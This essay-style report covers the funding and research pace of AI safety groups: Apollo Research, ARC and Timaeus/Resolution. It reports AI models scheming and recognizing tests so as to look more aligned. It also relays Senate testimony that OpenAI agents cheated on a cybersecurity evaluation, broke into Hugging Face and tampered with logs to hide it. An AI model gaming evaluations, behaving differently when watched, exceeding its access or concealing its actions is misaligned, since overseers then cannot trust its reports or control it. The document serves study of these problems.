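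Evaluation work also solved a problem that had worried Evan Hubinger, an early donor. He warned in 2023 that a small group might struggle to get access to the most advanced models, and that this would slow it down substantially. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had let Apollo test o1 before its release and had published findings in its safety document for the model. Apollo was also working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. A company has an obvious use for a test of a model it is about to release, but it's harder to see what it would gain by giving outsiders the same access to develop a new theory of how networks compute.

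Some of the evaluation team's work was slow. One project aimed to build a "model organism" of scheming, which is a model deliberately trained to scheme so that researchers can study it. The team wanted to show from start to finish how a model could become deceptive when its training rewarded only outcomes. They knew the project was ambitious, but it turned out to be much larger than they expected. After a year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that it had cut the project down to a small part of the original question. Finding out how deception arises is much harder than testing whether a given model can deceive.

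### Six months of silence and nine months on one framework

The interpretability team shared none of its work for the first six months because the founders worried that publishing it might help others build more capable AI. They later wrote that the lack of outside feedback had hurt them more than they expected, though they were still unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what they knew then. MIRI had made a similar choice in 2018 for partly the same reason, though its researchers also expected to think more freely in private.

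The team also tried to build a new interpretability framework and method from scratch in about nine months. The method, called the Local Interaction Basis, was meant to describe a network's activity in terms of features that interact as little as possible. The results were mostly negative, though the founders thought the underlying theory was still useful. They said the project struggled because the parts were hard to check separately, so it took a long time to get any signal about the whole, and because the team had moved on to large models before it was sure that the method worked on small ones.

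This was a slow feedback loop, since the team worked for much of a year before learning that the method did not work well. However, Sharkey's list of posts on the forum LessWrong includes eight on interpretability between mid-February and late August 2024, some by trainees he supervised. Most of these posts improved or criticized an existing method, the sparse autoencoder, so the team could publish regularly while its most ambitious project was failing.

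A sparse autoencoder works on a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few recurring patterns, which people can then try to label. Sharkey had done some of the early work on these tools but came to think they had deep problems. He gave an example in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an August 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Pictures of cats in two positions may produce two groups of activations, and a researcher might conclude that the network distinguishes between them. But the rest of the network may treat both groups simply as "cat".

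His team therefore began to break up the parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training and then uses to do its calculations. Sharkey explained the method to Filan (2025) in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*. It looks for pieces that must add up to the original network. Each piece should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

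A tiny invented network shows why it needs all three. Suppose the network takes two numbers, triples the first and quadruples the second. As a matrix, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two pieces on the right add up to the original, and an input of (5, 0) needs only the piece that triples. Each piece also has rank one, which roughly means it does only one thing. Without this simplicity requirement, a researcher could treat the whole network as a single piece. That piece would equal the original, and no input would need more than one piece, but the researcher would learn nothing from it.

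The computer starts with random pieces to find the ones in a larger network. For each batch of inputs, it runs the network, estimates how much each piece contributed to the output, and keeps only the most important. It then runs the network again with only those pieces and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original.

Filan asked whether a network has one true set of pieces for the method to find, and Sharkey was undecided. Researchers who design a toy network know which pieces the method should find, but no one knows this for a real network. This makes interpretability hard to judge, much like theory. A funder can see that a method recovers the right pieces in a toy network, but must partly trust that it would reveal deception in a frontier model.

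| Method | When it appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | By May 2024, at Apollo | Mostly negative results |
| Attribution-based parameter decomposition | January 2025, at Apollo | Worked on toy networks, but was expensive and very sensitive to its settings |
| Stochastic parameter decomposition | June 2025, after the team had moved | Cheaper and more stable, and recovered the expected pieces on toy problems |
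| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | May 2026, at Goodfire | Took the work on parameters to language models |

The January 2025 method also had a flaw in how it measured importance. It judged a piece by how much the output would change if that piece changed slightly. When a piece is already close to its best setting, small changes hardly affect the output, so the method could treat an essential piece as unimportant. The researchers replaced this part within five months, but nobody yet knows how long the approach will take to make an AI system safer.

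### Sharkey's move to Goodfire

In December 2024, Apollo's leaders wanted to expand their interpretability work. They thought that research in the field followed the interests of the big AI companies too closely, and that an organization outside those companies should improve and criticize the field's methods. "We would like to become that organization," they wrote, adding that they were looking for a large funder for this. A large philanthropic donor had already commissioned Apollo to design a programme for the whole field.

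About six months later, Sharkey had left for Goodfire, an interpretability startup, along with two colleagues, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that Apollo's leaders had decided it was better to "really double down on the evals side of things". This left his team "a bit in the lurch", but he said everyone had agreed it was the right step. He already knew Goodfire well because he had introduced two people who went on to found it. One of them, Tom McGrath, had been among Apollo's first official advisers.

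The interviewer suggested that Goodfire's $50 million funding round of April 2025 must have been an attraction, since interpretability needs a lot of computing power and Apollo depended on philanthropy. Sharkey fully agreed. He did not say that a donor had pressed Apollo to drop interpretability, or that the team had failed to produce enough. He was still somewhat involved with Apollo and had reason to be polite, so his account may leave out some of the disagreement. Even so, it suggests that Apollo could not pay for everything it wanted to do and kept the work for which it was best known.

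This looks like the selection effect that Wentworth describes, but it happened inside an organization, where leaders chose between two teams. Counting only organizations would not reveal it, because Apollo survived. The interpretability research also survived, with a much richer backer. That is evidence against the idea that slow research cannot attract money, although startup investors and donors to a theory group expect different things.

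After the move, Sharkey's forum posts became much less frequent, with none between June 2025 and May 2026, when the work on language models appeared. That would make sense if the team no longer had to show results so often, but forum posts are a rough guide to how a company's researchers spend their time.

### Visible results without steady money

Apollo's leaders complained in both of their first two progress reports about the time they spent raising money, even though the group had nearly everything that is supposed to make evaluation groups easy to fund. It had shown its work to ministers, appeared in the national press and tested a major model before release. After a year, its leaders said fundraising had taken more time than expected and left less time for research. Because they could not make firm offers quickly or match the salaries candidates expected, some of the people they wanted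 went to work in industry.

In December 2024, days after the scheming paper made headlines, Apollo was still seeking recurring, long-term commitments of $1 million or more from philanthropists. It had kept an average of nine months' runway since the spring and aimed never to drop below six. In 2023, Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each technical employee, including computing power. At that rate, the 15 staff it had by May 2024 would cost around $3 million a year, and a six-month reserve would take $1.5 million, almost exactly the size of Open Philanthropy's start-up grant.

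By its first anniversary, Apollo had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts, and it had grown from 7 to 15 people in about eight months. Open Philanthropy also gave Apollo $2,178,700 in general support, which brought its two listed grants to about $3.7 million. But in 2020, Open Philanthropy had promised MIRI $7.7 million over two years, when most of MIRI's new research was private. MIRI was 20 years old by then, while Apollo was less than two when it received its grants, so a long record may matter more to a funder than visible results.

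Apollo's popularity may even have worked against it. In 2023, its founders told donors on Manifund that several funders had given less, or nothing, because they assumed others would cover the whole budget. Any promising group would face this problem, whatever it worked on. A little-known theorist would not, but would have trouble finding the first donor.

### Becoming a company

On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose legal purpose includes a public benefit as well as a return for shareholders. It said it was making the change because the market for its evaluations and safety research was growing quickly and a non-profit would find it hard to serve that market at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It had also raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build software for companies that use AI coding agents.

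In 2023 the founders told donors that they planned to turn Apollo into a public benefit corporation within a year, partly to draw on more kinds of funding. They also worried that selling audits would give them bad incentives, and said that ideally Apollo would rely entirely on philanthropic or public money. Marcus Abramovitch, one of their supporters on Manifund, preferred that Apollo remain a non-profit. The change took about two and a half years.

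To protect its mission, Apollo reserved two seats on its future board for directors who are independent of both the company and its funders. These directors are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had advised Apollo since 2024. It is not yet clear whether such a director can hold out against investors when a large contract is at stake.

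Customers therefore help to explain how Apollo grew, but not why its founders chose evaluation, since they saw commercial income as a fallback. Apollo has earned money from both governments and frontier developers, while METR, which does similar work, takes no payment from AI companies. Both groups' founders decided what to study before they had customers. Apollo expects philanthropy to keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research, which fits Leicht's view of what companies will pay for.

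### Evaluations become the second priority

Four months later, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced a move from evaluating scheming to what the company calls the science of scheming, which studies whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. The company wrote that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" and made them its second priority, though it still found them useful for generating hypotheses about how companies train models now.

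Apollo's new agenda centres on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. For example, Apollo is studying whether misalignment gets worse as companies train models with rewards on longer and longer tasks. A similar question was too big for the model organism project in 2024. Apollo says some of the new questions are far easier to study than they were a year earlier, because researchers now have naturally occurring examples in frontier models. Carlsmith made the same observation about AI debate.

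If founders do evaluations mainly because they need something to show, we would expect them to turn to slower questions once they have money. The timing of Apollo's change fits this, since it came soon after the company raised money from investors. But Apollo gave a scientific reason, and its new agenda still depends on experiments rather than theory. In July the team published a paper on it, measuring how far training makes models pursue whatever they believe their grader will reward. The work will take longer to show a benefit, but the researchers can still publish results quickly.

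### Evaluation awareness

Another reason for the change is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. An invented company or a conveniently placed memo can reveal that a scenario is a test. In March 2025, Apollo reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation. That September, Hobbhahn told Wiblin that models might be getting better at noticing tests faster than testers were getting better at designing them. By May 2026, Apollo had found that models appear more aligned when their reasoning mentions oversight.

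A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of runs (0.1 × 10%). If the next model behaves the same way but recognizes 98% of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs and may report a fivefold improvement, although the model is no safer in real use.

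If the testers knew how often each model had recognized a test, they could correct for it. The best clue is the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, and the reasoning is becoming harder to read.

Hobbhahn made this point to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he answered, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. He considered training other models to translate a very brittle solution. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn,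 2026) defines scheming to include hiding a model's true capabilities, which capability scores are supposed to measure.

Chris Painter of METR also testified at the hearing about a test that went badly wrong. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the evaluation and spent days trying to hide it, in part by interfering with logs. This differs somewhat from the example, because these agents did not behave better under test. But anyone who looked only at their scores would have learned little about their skills and nothing about the break-in.

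In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argued that outside evaluators need to see much more than the finished model, and asked for the same access that employees have. It argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. In 2023, Apollo's researchers produced the insider-trading demonstration in five months with a publicly available model. A new group could still do something similar, but would be unlikely to persuade an AI company to let it watch a model in training. Apollo was in a position to ask after three years of work, much of it on quick tests of the kind it now considers insufficient.

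## ARC since 2025: giving theoretical work a measurable target

While Apollo was turning to slower questions, ARC's theorists kept working on their original question. In 2025 they chose a target that would let them find out quickly when a method failed.

### A problem with no scoreboard

ARC's original problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or training an AI to report what it knows even when its predictions don't show it. For example, an AI might predict what a bank's security cameras will show, so that guards can stop burglaries. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the AI may predict a normal picture of the vault even though its internal model of the world includes the burglar. Rewarding answers that look right to people is not enough, because people see only the normal picture. An AI that describes what people would believe earns the same reward as one that describes what is happening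 in the vault.

In early 2022 ARC offered cash prizes to outsiders for proposals and paid dozens of entrants, but nobody solved the problem. ARC's own researchers judged the entries. They could reward a proposal that got past every counterexample they knew, but the next counterexample might take an afternoon or two years to find. An outsider could hardly tell whether the winning entries had brought a solution closer.

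A visitor with a background in statistical physics recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that ELK made sense philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. ARC later turned to estimating networks' behavior from their structure, but ARC researcher Eric Neyman wrote in *Competing with sampling* that the group still had no benchmark for judging its progress or deciding when a method was good enough.

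### Why random tests miss rare failures

Neyman starts from a simple plan for training a safe model. Developers build a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and train it to do so less often. A model cleverer than the detector could fool it, but ARC hopes to deal with that separately. The 2025 goal concerns the difficulty of measuring how often catastrophes happen when they are too rare to turn up in tests.

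Random sampling, the usual way to estimate a network's average output, runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. If a single output typically differs from the true average by σ, the estimate is typically off by σ/√N, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many runs. Distinguishing a network that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs from one that outputs 1 on 50% takes about 10,000 runs. Since σ is about 0.5, that many runs gives a typical error of 0.005, half the gap between the two networks.

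Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of missing the failure entirely. It takes about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, and about 100 million to measure the rate to within 10%. A one-in-a-million failure rate may still be far too high for a model that answers billions of questions.

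Knowing how the network works can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a rare risk. Neyman gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, where analysis shows that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

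### The matching sampling principle

ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every type of network has a method that uses the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. The method receives the network's weights and an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the weights. If sampling uses N runs, the method may take about as long as those runs, and its average squared error must be no more than sampling's error of σ²/N.

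The explanation is meant for an algorithm, and ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and as hard for a person to understand. To keep an explanation from simply stating the right answer, the researchers require the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

The method must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined formally. Mainly, this means never assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a first analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep its estimate for all the others at 0 until the network's structure provided a reason to expect more 1s. This is useful if a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the problem Apollo encountered.

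ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have no structure to exploit. If the average depends on 1,024 effectively random computations and there is time to check 512, a clever method will do only slightly better than sampling. The researchers expect that a method that never does worse than sampling would do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The benchmark's relevance to safety depends on that expectation.

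### Results on random and trained networks

ARC began with networks that have random weights, as all networks do before training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each neuron sums its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The work received funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

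The average output of a single neuron can be calculated without running the network. If the neuron's total input, Z, follows the standard bell curve, its average output is E[max(Z, 0)] = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this from ten thousand samples would give a typical error of about 0.006. In a deep network, the later totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so Wu and colleagues track each layer's averages, how its neurons vary together, and finer departures from the bell curve. These quantities are called cumulants, and each layer's are calculated from those of the layer before.

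For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that their best method can match sampling's accuracy in roughly 1/n of the time, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. The proof applies when n is large and the user wants high accuracy. They then compared the method with sampling on networks with 256 neurons per layer, counting the arithmetic operations each used.

| Network | Weights | Result compared with sampling |
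|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers | Random | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 hidden layers | Random | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 hidden layers | Random | Worse in the version that tracks the most cumulants |
| 10 parameters | Trained | Much better |
| 32 parameters | Trained | Roughly equal |
| 432 parameters | Trained | No adequate estimate |

The advantage was clearest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers so that its average output became the probability of an unusual event. Using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. For an event that rare, sampling does worse than guessing zero. With N samples, the typical error is about √(p/N), where p is the event's probability. A guess of zero is off by p, which is smaller whenever p is below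 1/N.

These gains are measured in arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not seriously try to optimize it.

The trained networks in the table come from Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a list of two, the 10-parameter network only has to pick the smaller number, so it should switch its answer exactly along the line where the two are equal. ARC's researchers calculated from the weights that the network's actual line was off by about one part in 2,048, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2,048). This was very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs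 for the same precision.

The 432-parameter network handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found several neurons that track the largest numbers so far, and they built by hand a somewhat bigger network that uses the same idea and is right 99% of the time. But they could not turn this partial understanding into an estimate as good as sampling. They would consider doing so for most of the larger networks in the collection "a major research breakthrough".

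ARC can beat sampling on a random network with about 330,000 weights (five tables of 256 × 256) but not on a trained one with 432 parameters. Its method tracks the simplest departures from the bell curve, while training can make some complicated ones important. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The inductive step would be to update the explanation every time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

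### Learning sooner that a method is wrong

Neyman wrote that in 2025 ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He credited the new goal, which was more concrete than earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. Neyman works at ARC and was recruiting for it in the post, so his word alone is not strong evidence. Progress towards a new goal is also hard to compare with progress towards an old one.

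ARC's own method is better evidence. ARC published the general technique, cumulant propagation, in 2022, but its researchers say they found the details that make it accurate only because they reorganized their work around beating sampling. When Wu and colleagues removed two of those details, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the method could no longer match sampling on very wide networks. Without a standard for comparison, a researcher could easily have kept the flawed version, since its estimates still came from a sensible theory.

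When Neyman wrote his post, ARC had been working on random networks for a couple of months. It already had experiments showing that its method could compete with sampling, and a proof that it was still checking. The paper appeared in May 2026. Comparing a method with sampling on small networks is quick once the code is written, so ARC can now discard a bad idea within a few weeks, even though a publishable theorem still takes much longer.

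The target also made the work easier to share. The visitor who had struggled to connect ELK with experiments spent two weeks at ARC on small projects and found the problems "astonishingly concrete". Michael Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group can give different types of network to academics who already understand them. That would have been difficult with ELK, because newcomers first had to learn what ARC counted as a good answer.

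### A public contest

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened a competition on random neural networks. AIcrowd gave entrants the weights of each network and a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. It scored their estimates of the average output of each neuron in the final layer. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The two main phases together offered $150,000 in prizes.

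The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. ARC's approach did not win. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, many of which replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organizers chose networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive.

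The first phase also showed how quickly researchers can rule out ideas when they have a score. The security engineer jamesrahenry, who came 133rd of 311, describes how one team replaced a single quantity inside its method with the true value and measured the improvement, which is the most that any idea could gain by improving that quantity. With perfect averages and correlations at every layer, the standard formula method would still have come only about fifth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), the same entrant's summary of the write-ups, reports that the team ruled out 54 families of methods this way, using about 15 minutes of computing for each. Of the team's 396 recorded findings, 113 corrected earlier conclusions.

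A score also encourages people to pursue the score itself. Entrants looked for operations that the organizers' software failed to count, and one found and reported a bug. The organizers removed two leading entries whose results no published technique could explain. Two teams found that multiplying the formula's answer by about 0.992 cut the error to a third, but nobody knew why. ARC had anticipated something like this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it set aside separate prizes for the methods it judged to have added most to its understanding, and said it was less interested in heavy sampling and fine-tuned constants. Entrants for those prizes depended on ARC's judgement, as they had in the ELK contest, although this time anyone could check how well a method performed.

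According to nearly every late write-up, language models largely ran the experiments under human direction. ARC had encouraged this, partly to learn how well AI systems could do on a task with a well-defined score. If a clear target lets AI do more of the research, it could speed up theoretical work in a way that an open-ended problem like ELK probably could not.

### Christiano's case for returning

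Christiano, previously head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In September he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a meaningful risk that people would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. His return to ARC is an exception to the idea that people who expect powerful AI soon will avoid theory.

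He explained it by estimating a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Many of those methods could fail for the same reason. For example, training might reliably produce models that do whatever avoids a penalty, however developers adjust the training. If that happened, the world might gain a few months or years by slowing down, but people would be too busy with immediate threats to think of something new. He would rather do some of that thinking in advance. He considers ARC the most promising single backup plan and thinks the field undervalues its kind of work.

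ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour through training, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

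He also wrote that because ARC is now making a specific, falsifiable bet, if it fails, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC has told contestants that if nobody can handle random networks well enough, it wants to learn that early and give up on the project. By comparison, MIRI took about three years to give up on its private programme.

Early signs of failure are valuable to a funder. In a made-up example, a four-year project costs $5 million a year and has a 10% chance of success. If the funder always pays for all four years, it spends $20 million per project, or $200 million per success. If half of the failures become obvious after one year and the funder stops those projects then, the average cost falls to $13.25 million per project (0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 20), or about $133 million per success. Each project still has a 10% chance of success, but the funder can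 back about 50% more projects for the same money.

Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, and he published them while recruiting staff. In a November interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence.

### Is ARC measuring the right thing?

The most obvious objection is that beating sampling is a proxy for alignment. Winer writes that before ARC could align a powerful model, it would also have to detect new structure as training adds it, handle messy inputs from real users, and define mathematically which behaviour to reward. ARC has spent very little time on the last two, and Winer wrote in June 2026 that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about structure. He added that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

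The benchmark also leaves out much of what made ELK important. A tampered camera gives a reassuring picture for the wrong reason, and ARC hopes one day to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Winer said he could not explain how this detection would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. ARC has mostly put it on hold while it studies why models perform well.

Another worry is that the competition uses random networks, which have learned nothing and so have no goals to hide. Scale is also a worry, because the largest trained network that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters, while frontier models have trillions. When a contestant asked why the competition did not use trained networks, ARC replied that entrants could use large amounts of computing in advance to learn to predict such networks' outputs, and that methods based on analysing the network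 would struggle to beat those predictions. Using random networks makes the competition easier to score fairly, but it leaves out the networks ARC cares about.

ARC argues for studying random networks first because trained networks still contain all the messiness of random ones, with more structure on top. On this view, researchers who cannot analyse the messiness will not know whether their explanation of a trained network has missed something important. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that methods developed on random networks will work on trained ones.

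Critics could call this a streetlight search, after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. ARC moved from a problem on which it could hardly show progress to one on which it could, as Wentworth's model predicts. The organizers also made the contest networks wider and shallower, which might look like adjusting the contest to suit ARC's method.

But ARC chose the target for more than its ease of measurement. Neyman derived it from a specific obstacle to training safe models, the difficulty of estimating rare catastrophes. ARC has also published the cases in which its methods lose, and its theory had already predicted that the methods would do better on wide, shallow networks. The streetlight objection will become stronger if ARC keeps improving its results on random networks but not on trained ones. That is easy to check because anyone can test a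 new method on the public 432-parameter network.

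## Timaeus and the UK Alignment Project: theory that found funding

ARC had been running for about four years when it chose a measurable target. Timaeus launched in October 2023 with an idea from pure mathematics and tried to produce measurements within months. The UK government later opened the Alignment Project, a fund that invited theorists as well as experimenters to work on AI. Then, less than three years after Timaeus launched, its leaders helped found Resolution, which won the largest grant for technical AI safety that Coefficient Giving had made. Theoretical work can evidently get funding, which raises the question of what these funders were able to judge.

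### The geometry behind Timaeus

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it does on its training data. The loss forms a landscape in which each location is one setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. A neural network's landscape has valleys where many settings do equally well, whereas traditional statistics assumes a rounded bowl with a single best setting at the bottom. Mathematicians call models with such valleys singular, and Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory to describe how they learn.

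The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the region of good parameter settings shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its loss is *a*² + *b*², the settings with a loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. If the loss is just *a*², and *b* can be anything from −1 to 1, the good settings fill a strip of area 4√ε, which becomes only ten times smaller. The area is proportional to ε^λ, so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A low coefficient means the solution is simple, because the parameters do not have to be very precise.

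Watanabe's theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting by how well it fits the data. After *n* examples, it roughly favours the region with the lowest value of *nL* + λ ln *n*, where *L* is the loss in that region. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while an intricate one has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 20. The crude solution has the lower total after 1,000 examples, 135 against 218, but the intricate one has the lower total after 10,000, 984 against 1,046. The learner switches at about 6,600 examples, a change physicists would call a phase transition, like water freezing.

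Timaeus's founders suspected that real networks also acquire much of their internal structure in transitions like this one. They called their approach developmental interpretability. If researchers could detect the transitions during training, they might eventually notice a dangerous ability or goal as it formed. Timaeus also said it expected to create evaluations informed by its research, so from the start it offered a practical use for the theory that outsiders could already understand.

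Real networks do not learn as the ideal learner does. A commenter on the launch announcement asked whether anyone had found true phase transitions outside toy networks, since a sudden improvement during training can have other causes. Someone defending the agenda replied that sudden changes during training are distinct from the phase transitions in the Bayesian theory, and conceded that the link between them was not obvious. They added that nobody had yet established the Bayesian kind in larger networks, though there was good reason to expect them.

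### The first year's money and results

Timaeus's first funding was a $142,000 grant through Manifund, the site where Apollo Research had raised money that summer. Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch led the grant. Hubinger and Abramovitch had also supported Apollo, so both backed an evaluation group and a mathematical one within months of each other. Hubinger became one of Timaeus's two advisers.

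Apollo had started with roughly $2.2 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, which was about 15 times what Timaeus announced. Hobbhahn had said in 2023 that he would give this line of research $500,000 or more, at least three and a half times Timaeus's figure. Apollo had more staff to pay, which accounts for some of the gap, but the large institutional funder backed the evaluators rather than the theorists.

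Timaeus began with the assumptions most likely to make it fail. The founders did not know whether anyone could estimate the learning coefficient in large networks, or how common phase transitions were. To estimate the coefficient, researchers take a trained network, let random noise move its parameters around near their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. The loss rises very little in a wide valley of the loss landscape. This method gives an estimate for a real network, even though the underlying theory describes an ideal learner.

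Timaeus (2024) reported its first results about four months after the launch. Murfet, the mathematician who established the research agenda, later summarized the rest of that year.

| Network | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition | Very few | Transitions consistent with the theory, which the learning coefficient detected |
| Small transformer trained on linear regression | 50,000 | Separate stages of learning |
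| Small language model | 3 million | Separate stages of learning, some of them previously hidden |
| Deep linear networks, which are simplified networks | Up to 100 million | Accurate estimates of the learning coefficient |
| Larger models, by the end of 2024 | Billions | The main techniques still worked |

The researchers also learned from the small networks that part of the original picture was wrong. The changes were not always quick when measured in training steps, so Timaeus stopped stressing phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. It no longer expected all of a network's structure to form this way, only enough to make the approach worthwhile. Timaeus found the error within months, much sooner than MIRI learned that its private programme was failing. A critic could still say that Timaeus had weakened its prediction to fit the data.

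Timaeus's record also reflected more than four months of work, because two of the papers it listed were mostly or entirely complete before the launch. Murfet was a tenured mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and his research group there worked closely with Timaeus. So the university had supported part of the slowest stage, in which a mathematician works out whether a theory might apply to a new subject, before any safety donor had to make a funding decision.

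By then Timaeus had six people, who accepted pay well below the usual rates in AI safety. It had enough money to last until October 2024 and was still raising more. It also promised "tight feedback loops" between theory and experiment, and regular publication of partial results. We would expect such promises from a group that must convince donors again within eight months, but they also describe a sensible way to test a theory, and Timaeus had already worked like this.

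The jump from millions of parameters to billions in one year isn't directly comparable to ARC's work on a 32-parameter network, because the two groups are attempting different things. The learning coefficient summarizes the loss landscape around a trained network's parameters in a single number. This is much easier to compute for large networks than ARC's estimates, but it doesn't show what the network has learned or whether it is safe.

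### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus grew slowly during 2025. It advertised for research leads, scientists and engineers to start that April, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year, less than half the salaries ARC had advertised in 2022. It later advertised for another engineer to start in the autumn, and by then it planned to gather its remote staff in Berkeley, Melbourne and London.

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders joined with the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute to found a new nonprofit, first called Sequent and then Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described its research as a portfolio of under-resourced bets. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, would lead the research. He had helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback and had co-written the debate proposal. Murfet, who had given up tenure to direct research at Timaeus, was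 another founder.

Resolution wrote that AI safety had no large organization focused on theory, and that none of the theory nonprofits had yet changed how companies build frontier models. It planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million.

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the funder promised $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and the group's computing needs. The confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The total is more than 1,100 times the Manifund grant that Timaeus announced in 2023.

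Nobody can find out in six weeks whether a theory will help to align superintelligence. Coefficient Giving was presumably relying on what it already knew about the founders, as it had under its old name with MIRI. The conditions on the $52 million also suggest this, since they concern staff and computing and do not require any scientific result.

Resolution had also found a way to spend a lot of money on theory: it wants to buy large amounts of computing so that AI systems can attempt proofs and run experiments under human direction. Its founders also expected one large organization to raise money more easily than several small ones. A single organization suits a funder with too few people to vet projects, because the funder can allocate $160 million in one decision, although the theory itself is no easier to judge.

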